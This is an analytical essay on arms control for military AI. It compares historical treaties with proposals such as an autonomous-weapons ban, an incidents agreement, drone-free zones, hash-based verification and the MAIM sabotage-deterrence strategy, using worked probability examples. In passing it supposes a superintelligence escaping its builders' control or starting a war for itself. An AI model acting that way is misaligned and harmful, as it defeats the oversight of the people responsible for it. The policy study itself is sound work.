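The Incidents at Sea Agreement was a response to American and Soviet warships following each other closely and sometimes colliding. It required captains to keep their distance, signal their intentions and stop practising attacks on each other's ships. Because it did not limit weapons, there was nothing to inspect, and neither navy had to reveal secrets. Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, but the agreement survived, as did the annual meetings at which officers could complain. The agreement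 is evidence that hostile states can agree on measures to slow a crisis loop while their arming loop continues.

The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles but did not prevent their return. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. When the United States withdrew, it also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles of the class it banned. Adding a third rival causes a similar problem in Richardson's equations for arms races.

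Chemical weapons were easier to give up, partly because armies used them for few tasks. Inspections therefore revealed little about other forces. They posed a greater risk to the chemical industry, which pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets, as Vaynman and Volpe note. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and now covers nearly every country. Syria joined in 2013, but international investigators later found that its forces had continued to use chemical weapons.

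Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the landmine ban, which governments negotiated outside the CCW to avoid its consensus rule. The United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the ban so they could mine their borders. These withdrawals are better evidence of rules weakening under pressure from a rival than anything in the public record on military AI. They don't show a complete feedback loop, though, because Russia never accepted the ban and so had no limit to loosen in response.

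### The expiry of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, and provided for inspections and regular exchanges of data. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would stay within the numerical limits. Washington had still not settled on a successor by August 2026, according to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026).

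The expiry of New START is a poor sign for military AI. Long-range missiles are among the easiest weapons to limit, because satellites can see their silos and the missiles have few other uses. Washington and Moscow also had half a century of experience with arms agreements. If they cannot maintain a limit on missiles, better ways to verify software are unlikely to be enough on their own to maintain one on military AI. The expiry does not mean that limits never worked, since New START was in force for 15 years, including through Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and most of the first four years of the full-scale war in Ukraine.

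### The sceptics' case

Michaela Dodge thinks the United States would probably be safer without arms control treaties. In a study published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank critical of arms control, she argues that hostile states build weapons to achieve political goals and will not give up the ones they need. She also argues that democracies keep their promises, while autocracies cheat when a limit becomes inconvenient. She builds on Colin Gray's view that the same hostility that makes arms control desirable also makes it fail.

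Dodge also disputes the arming loop. American restraint after the Cold War did not stop China from expanding its nuclear forces. Many people expected a new arms race when the United States abandoned the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, but it signed an agreement with Russia to cut offensive weapons that same year. These cases count against the idea that rivals simply copy each other, but not against every form of the loop. China may have been responding to American missile defences, American conventional forces or India, and Russia was short of money in 2002.

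Her best evidence comes from Germany after the First World War. The Allies had nearly unlimited inspection rights for several years and knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles, but did little about it. In a 1935 naval agreement, Britain then allowed Germany a larger fleet, and Germany violated that agreement too. The battleship *Bismarck* displaced 41,700 tons instead of the declared 35,000, and the cruiser *Admiral Hipper* 14,475 instead of 10,000. A British official suggested that the German designers had simply not been "meticulously accurate". According to Dodge's summary, Germany exceeded the Washington treaty's limits, but Germany never signed that treaty. The episode still weakens the claim that spies could easily monitor warships, because they could count hulls but missed that a cruiser was nearly 45% heavier than declared.

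A stronger version of the sceptics' argument is that treaties bind only states that would have held back anyway. The six precedents give it mixed support. The landmine ban fits it best, since the largest military powers stayed out and several members vulnerable to attack left. The failure of the Baruch Plan fits Gray's view that hostility defeats arms control. But the naval powers were not holding back before the 1922 treaty, since they were already building some of the ships that they then scrapped. Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union, an autocracy, destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, while American inspectors watched. Relations were improving by then, as Gray would have predicted, but nothing suggests that either government would have given up all these missiles while the other kept its own.

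A state that "would have held back anyway" may be willing to do so whatever its rival does, or only if its rival does the same. A treaty is useful only in the second case, and even then it is not always necessary. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspections, though the Cold War was ending and both wanted to keep the weapons out of dangerous hands as the Soviet Union broke up.

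Dodge's point about enforcement is the most damaging to Coe and Vaynman's model, which assumes that A punishes every violation it detects. If B expects A to overlook half of them, the lowest detection rate that deters B in the numerical example doubles from 42% to 83%, even if inspectors learn nothing else. Governments have reasons to overlook violations, since a leader who has praised a treaty does not want to announce that it has failed. The British Admiralty found excuses for a battleship 6,700 tons over its limit, and a suspicious change in a drone's software would be much easier to explain away.

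## Proposed institutions for military AI

Proposals for slowing the escalation loops range from a telephone line between two armies to a treaty that would outlaw war. To compare them, suppose an autonomous drone belonging to state A flies into land that state B also claims and kills four of B's soldiers. B's generals want to bomb the drone's base before A can launch more drones. B's president has an hour to decide and knows little about why the drone attacked. A's president has the same hour and may know no more. A local commander may have ordered the attack, the software may have made a mistake, or someone may have fed the drone false signals.

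In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn of an AI system that patrols a border, mistakes warning shots for an attack, and returns fire or recommends it. Both governments would need to know whether the attack was deliberate, and few of the proposed institutions could tell them within an hour.

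### A treaty that bans some weapons and regulates the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2026) would ban two kinds:

- unpredictable weapons, whose working and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain
- weapons that directly target people, whether by design or in use

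Armies could still use other autonomous weapons, but only within limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. No civilians could be present, and a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC also recommended restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. That would allow an attack on a tank but not on a civilian bridge that an army is using.

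The ban on targeting people rests partly on the legal protection of soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A weapon that cannot recognise them may kill people who have stopped fighting. The ICRC also warns that police could adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows officers to use force only as a last resort.

These rules are stricter than any of the national ones. Russia's use of the drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would have broken them, because the drone was searching for targets among civilians. The treaty would mainly slow the rule-weakening loop, since a government that loosened its limits would be breaking the law instead of revising its own policy. It would not cap the number of weapons, so the arming loop could continue.

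Before the CCW conference of November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called negotiations with a deadline "the only credible way" to respond to autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, 98 states backed binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference instead gave its experts two years to draft an instrument that may not be binding. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. They could finish one without Russia or the United States, as governments did with landmines.

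A treaty without the main military powers may not prevent an arms race. *Global, selective, or both?* argues that only global agreements can, because once one country develops AI weapons, others have an incentive to follow. The ICRC answers doubts about bans by citing the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which banned those weapons before their use became widespread. But the United States, Russia and China all joined that protocol, so it is good evidence for acting early but weak evidence for going ahead without the main military powers. It may also be too late to act early, since Russia is already using drones that choose their own targets.

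A treaty without the main powers would do little about their own rivalry, but it could still help smaller rivals if both joined.

Because autonomy is invisible from outside, a party could leave the software for targeting people switched off until a war began, or falsely claim that an operator had approved each strike. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would make the second excuse less useful by regulating military AI according to what it does. Their rules would cover any system that meets two conditions:

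- It needs machine learning to function, and this creates risks such as misidentifying targets or behaving unpredictably in unfamiliar places.
- It helps to choose targets or advises on the use of lethal force, with or without human oversight.

This definition would cover decision-support systems such as Maven, so adding an operator to approve the software's choices would not exempt a weapon. It would exclude older weapons that home in on radar signals in a simple, predictable way. Its breadth is a drawback, because armed forces that resist rules for a few autonomous weapons will probably resist rules for most of their new software even more.

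The treaty would be more useful before the border incident than after it, because a working off switch and limits on where a drone may operate would make a stray attack less likely. After the incident, the treaty would not help B determine whether A meant to attack. It might even make B more suspicious, since A would have less of an excuse for killing four soldiers with a weapon that targets people if it had promised not to field such weapons.

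### An autonomous incidents agreement

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an arrangement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. To slow the crisis loop, rivals would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and notify each other in ways that could keep an accident from escalating. Two rivals can do this on their own, without giving up any weapons. The United States and China could build on their existing talks about incidents at sea and on the AI channel they announced in September 2026.

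According to the article, the original naval agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly", and a version for autonomous systems would probably work best in peacetime. Even with the agreement, each side would remain unsure how much autonomy the other's weapons had.

A government could abuse the agreement by calling a deliberate attack an accident. How much A's call reassures B depends on how often B expects A to lie. Suppose B at first considers a deliberate attack and an accident equally likely, and believes that A would claim an accident after every real accident and after 80% of deliberate attacks. When A calls to say that it was an accident, B's estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate falls only from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44%.

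Suppose A also grounds all its drones along the border, where B's radars can confirm it. B thinks A would do this after only 20% of deliberate attacks, because an attacker would want to follow up its advantage. B's estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate then falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. A can ground its drones before it knows what went wrong, which matters if it has only an hour. An incidents agreement should therefore specify what the drone's owner must do immediately, as well as whom it must call.

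The strongest objection is that shared information could expose weaknesses or help a rival make its own AI more reliable, and therefore more effective. The article therefore suggests sharing only methods that improve safety without improving capability. It models this on the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, but says nobody yet knows how this would work for AI. Grounding drones largely avoids the problem because it reveals little about their software, but it would temporarily weaken A on a disputed border. A will be more willing to accept this if it has other ways to defend itself.

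### Limits on places and numbers

The ICRC's proposal includes "limits on the duration, scale and geographic scope of operation", which govern how armies use a weapon. Rivals could go further by keeping drones away from a border, or by capping how many each side owns and letting inspectors count them.

A drone-free zone would slow the crisis loop by giving both sides time to react. A drone flying at 180 km/h, roughly the speed of a Shahed, needs 20 minutes to cross a zone 60 km wide. A jet-powered drone flying at 600 km/h needs six minutes. A zone requires fewer inspectors than a cap because radar can detect many violations, although small, low-flying drones are easy to miss. A state could cheat by launching drones from hidden sites inside the zone.

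A and B disagree about where the border is, so they could define the zone by map coordinates instead and state that these do not settle who owns the land. India and China agreed in 1996 to keep combat aircraft at least ten kilometres from a line whose exact position they still dispute.

In the border incident, B might see the drone coming and shoot it down before it killed anyone. If the drone got through, B could check whether A had sent others. One drone in a zone that A normally respects looks more like a mistake than fifty would, though it could be a deliberate test of B's defences.

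Caps on the number of weapons would act on the arming loop, but they work poorly for cheap weapons that can be built quickly. Russia reportedly produces about 3,500 jet-powered strike drones a month. At that rate, a state holding 5,000 drones under a cap could double its stock in about six weeks. Any third state whose arsenal worried either rival would also have to accept a cap, or the rivals would have a reason to keep building.

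Inspectors could check declared drones efficiently by examining a random sample. If 10% of the drones contained banned software that inspectors could recognise, a sample of 29 would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. But sampling declared drones cannot reveal a second stockpile in a warehouse the inspectors don't know about, or show what software A will install after they leave. Caps are therefore most practical for large, long-range drones, which are harder to hide than FPVs.

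### Verification of software and computing

All these agreements would work better if rivals could confirm what a weapon's software does. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain why nuclear arms control methods are hard to apply to AI. INF inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and experts from both countries could check the result against a physical standard. No comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm.

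Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI, and see confidence-building measures as another option. They judge that the methods of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, are not mature enough to produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive. They also note that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change before negotiators finish.

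A simpler method can check only whether software has been changed. A program can turn a software file into a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the file. Software companies routinely use hashes to check that a file is the one they released. An inspector could use them to confirm that a drone still runs the version both sides approved. But the inspector would have to trust the device that reads the file, and a hash can't show how the software will behave in untested situations.

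Hashes could also strengthen the secure records that Altmann and Sauer proposed. One way to do it would be:

1. A's drones and control stations record every order, sensor reading and choice of target.
2. A program computes a hash from each entry together with the previous hash, so changing an old entry would change every hash after it.
3. Every few minutes, A sends B the latest hash, which does not reveal what the entries contain.
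4. After an incident, A discloses the last part of the record, and B recomputes the hashes to check that nobody has rewritten it.

This would prevent A from inventing a record after the attack. A could still record false information from the start, or hide an order by giving it in person. A drone without a radio link could not send anything in flight, but A could send a hash of the drone's mission instructions before take-off.

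In the border incident, such records would help only if they arrived in time. Suppose that A could provide a convincing record within an hour after half of real accidents, and could fake one after 10% of deliberate attacks. If B again starts with a 50% estimate that the attack was deliberate, a convincing record lowers that estimate to 17%, but receiving no record raises it to 64%. A promise to share records could therefore make a crisis worse whenever the drone burned or the link failed. The parties would have to agree in advance that a missing record proves little, and B might not accept that after losing four soldiers.

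Checking computing centres raises the same conflict between proof and secrecy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI systems could inspect a centre's code on site and report only whether it complied with an agreement, an idea they call "speculative but increasingly plausible". Both sides could in principle wipe the AI inspector afterwards, which they couldn't do with a human. But neither side would trust an inspector that the other had built or could tamper with. Building it together might help, although each side would still have to verify it before relying on its reports.

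| Method | What it can already do | What remains a proposal between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and satellites | Show many drone flights and large computing centres | Showing how autonomous a drone is |
| Hashes | Confirm that a file has not changed | A reader that both sides trust inside a rival's weapon |
| Linked records | Reveal that someone has rewritten old entries | Sharing weapons records within an hour |
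| Tests and interpretability | Find some errors | Proof that software has no hidden or unexpected behaviour |
| AI inspectors | Analyse code | A confidential verdict that both sides accept |

Verification could slow the arming and rule-weakening loops by making governments less likely to assume the worst about each other. It needs rival governments to take part and, for computing centres, the companies that own them. The easiest way to cheat would be to show inspectors one set of weapons and hide another.

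### An international agency or a world authority

According to *Solutions for frontier AI safety*, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and governments discussed it in Geneva the following week. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can carry out inspections.

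Some campaigners want an agency that can limit the computing used for AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) proposes a worldwide limit for the most advanced AI, along with emergency plans, communication channels and protection for whistleblowers. It leaves the agency that would enforce the limit to later negotiations. A cap could restrict the most capable models used for planning or cyberattacks, but it would hardly affect drones, which can run on cheap minicomputers.

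In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) worry that a state might use an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to wage a war for world domination, or that the AI might start such a war for itself. Members of their proposed treaty would promise not to declare or wage war on other states and would take complaints to the United Nations. An optional protocol would cover civil wars, and a companion convention would forbid members to develop or keep cyberweapons or superintelligence weapons.

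Carayannis and Draper think a peace treaty could win support from governments for the same reasons that Britain and the United States accepted the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Mantilla, whose research they rely on, found that both governments acted out of self-interest but also wanted to look civilised and avoid condemnation. Carayannis and Draper also hope that a superintelligence would take the treaty as a sign that peace is a basic human value, and would hesitate to go to war. Nobody can test that hope today. The comparison with Geneva is also optimistic, because those conventions regulate conduct in war and do not require a government to give up war or any weapon.

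If every major power joined and complied, the treaty would weaken all three loops by removing the fear of attack. But it would come into force once 40 states had ratified it, and Carayannis and Draper count about 36 UN members without armed forces. In principle, it could therefore take effect while binding hardly any armies. The treaty also creates no new enforcer. The UN Charter already prohibits the use of force between states, and the United States, Russia and China can each veto enforcement by the Security Council. Troop movements and attacks are easy enough to see, so a government that wanted to cheat would claim self-defence or avoid the word "war", as Russia did when it called its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation".

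Country B could complain to the UN after the drone attack, but no council would reach a verdict within an hour. An agency would help only if it were already receiving both sides' flight data and had staff on duty at all times. Its staff could then tell both presidents whether country A's records matched B's radar tracks. This would require trusted technicians and a reliable connection, but no power to punish.

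### Could a world authority become a tyranny?

Forcing the United States, China or Russia to obey would require an authority stronger than any of them. If a dictator or a small group of officials took it over, no outside power could resist. People might never be able to remove a tyrannical world government, whereas a bad treaty can lapse.

Military AI makes the danger worse. Rulers depend on soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that autocrats may favour robots for this reason, since a few loyalists could operate many of them from a central command post. A world authority with its own robot army could escape the same check. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if a state wins the race for superintelligence, AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime there "unshakable". A world authority could use the same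 tools.

The best reply is to give the authority less power. An agency could inspect and report while its members kept their own weapons and decided together how to respond to violations. It could have a fixed term, and no single country could both supply its leaders and control its data. This arrangement is close to Deudney's idea of mutual restraints.

Each of these safeguards also makes the agency less able to stop a great power. An agency that can only report violations relies on governments to act, and governments have often ignored violations. The tyranny objection is therefore very strong against a world police force and fairly weak against an inspectorate, and the argument about military AI requires only an inspectorate. But a determined great power could leave an agreement that only an inspectorate upheld.

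### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer a strategy that starts from the absence of any common authority. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. It concerns attempts to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. If one state builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, every other state is in danger.
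2. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others.
3. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds.
4. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try.

The threatened measures escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on computing centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this deterrent already exists in rough form and that it "stabilizes the strategic landscape without lengthy treaty negotiations". They reject voluntary moratoriums because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities that a moratorium would restrict, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

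The strategy might slow the arming and rule-weakening loops in the race for superintelligence, but it would not stop states from building drones. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to adopt AI-enabled weapons and make their own drones. The strategy requires no signed agreement, but the main AI powers must be able to find and damage each other's projects, and each must know that its rivals can do so.

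A government could try to evade the threat by hiding its project or building it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that spies and saboteurs could still get in. This argument is probably right for the largest data centres, but it is weaker if a dangerous project can run on many smaller ones. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that later AI may need fewer computers in one place.

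The greatest problem is deciding which projects to attack. Suppose that 2 of a rival's 100 large computing centres are working on a destabilising project. Spies identify 90% of the dangerous centres but also wrongly suspect 5% of the harmless ones. On average, they would suspect 1.8 dangerous centres and 4.9 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of the suspected centres would be harmless. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, that share would fall to about a third.

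Sabotage could also begin the crisis loop that deterrence should prevent. As a rival's project nears completion, waiting becomes more dangerous, so each side has a growing reason to act early on poor evidence. The victim might retaliate against power stations or take a cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement could unravel, and they propose several ways to steady it:

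- agreeing on what each step of the ladder means
- placing computing centres far from cities
- allowing inspections
- promising not to fortify the centres
- giving both sides joint off switches

These measures are sensible, but most are agreements between rivals, and inspections bring back the problem of trust. The strategy weakens the claim that only a shared institution can restrain an arms race, since fear of sabotage might do so without one. However, its supporters say it would be safer with some shared rules.

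MAIM would help very little in the border incident. Threatening A's computing centres would not help B find out who sent the drone. Attacking them might let B retaliate without killing anyone, as the United States did with a cyberattack after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019. But if A thought the attack was aimed at its most important AI project, the dispute over four deaths could become much larger.

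### Do limits favour states that cheat?

A government that keeps its promises may face a rival that does not, and how much it then loses depends on what it gave up. It loses little by keeping a drone-free zone or answering a hotline, because it still has its weapons. It also loses little by giving up weapons it considers too unreliable to use. It loses more under a cap, which removes forces it would otherwise have kept.

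The level of a cap makes a large difference. Suppose a cheater secretly builds 3,500 long-range drones a month while its rival obeys the limit.

| Cap for each side | Cheater's advantage if detection takes one month | If detection takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.7 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 20,000 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

A low cap would shrink the arsenals further but would also increase the reward for cheating. A cautious government should therefore prefer a fairly high cap at first, and lower it only as inspections improve. It should also insist that short-range interceptors remain unlimited, because they would protect it against a cheater while posing little threat to an honest neighbour.

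Detection may also be uneven. Whistleblower protections like those in the compute treaty would expose more cheating in countries where engineers can safely talk to journalists or legislators. US violations could then become public while China's stayed secret. Inspections would only partly correct this imbalance.

Without a treaty, a rival can openly build the weapons that a cheater would build, and inspectors have no right to look. The objection that a rival might cheat is strongest when an agreement persuades a government to disarm or to stop watching that rival, and much weaker when the government keeps its defences and gains information.

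### How the designs compare

The times below are rough estimates that assume serious talks begin soon. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal for 25 days of negotiation over three sessions in 2027, which suggests roughly how short a treaty's schedule could be. Ratification would then take more time.

| Design | Likely effect | Feasibility | Time to establish |
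|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Slows the rule-weakening loop among members | Good without the United States and Russia; poor with them | 2 to 4 years without them; unknown with them |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Slows the crisis loop, especially if it requires visible steps such as grounding drones | Good in peacetime | 6 months to 2 years |
| Drone-free border zones | Give both sides time and make accidents less likely | Fair | 1 to 3 years |
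| Caps on numbers with inspection | Slow the arming loop | Fair for large drones; poor for small ones | 5 years or more |
| Verification of software and computing | Makes other agreements easier to trust | Fair for records; poor for proving what software will do | 2 to 5 years for records; unknown for the rest |
| International inspectorate | Could slow the arming and rule-weakening loops | Poor while the main powers reject binding rules | 5 to 10 years |
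| World authority with its own forces | Could stop all three loops, but could become a tyranny | Very poor | Decades, if ever |
| Threatened sabotage | May slow a race for superintelligence but could start a crisis; does not limit drones | The means partly exist; the thresholds are unclear | Partly in place; years to agree on safeguards |
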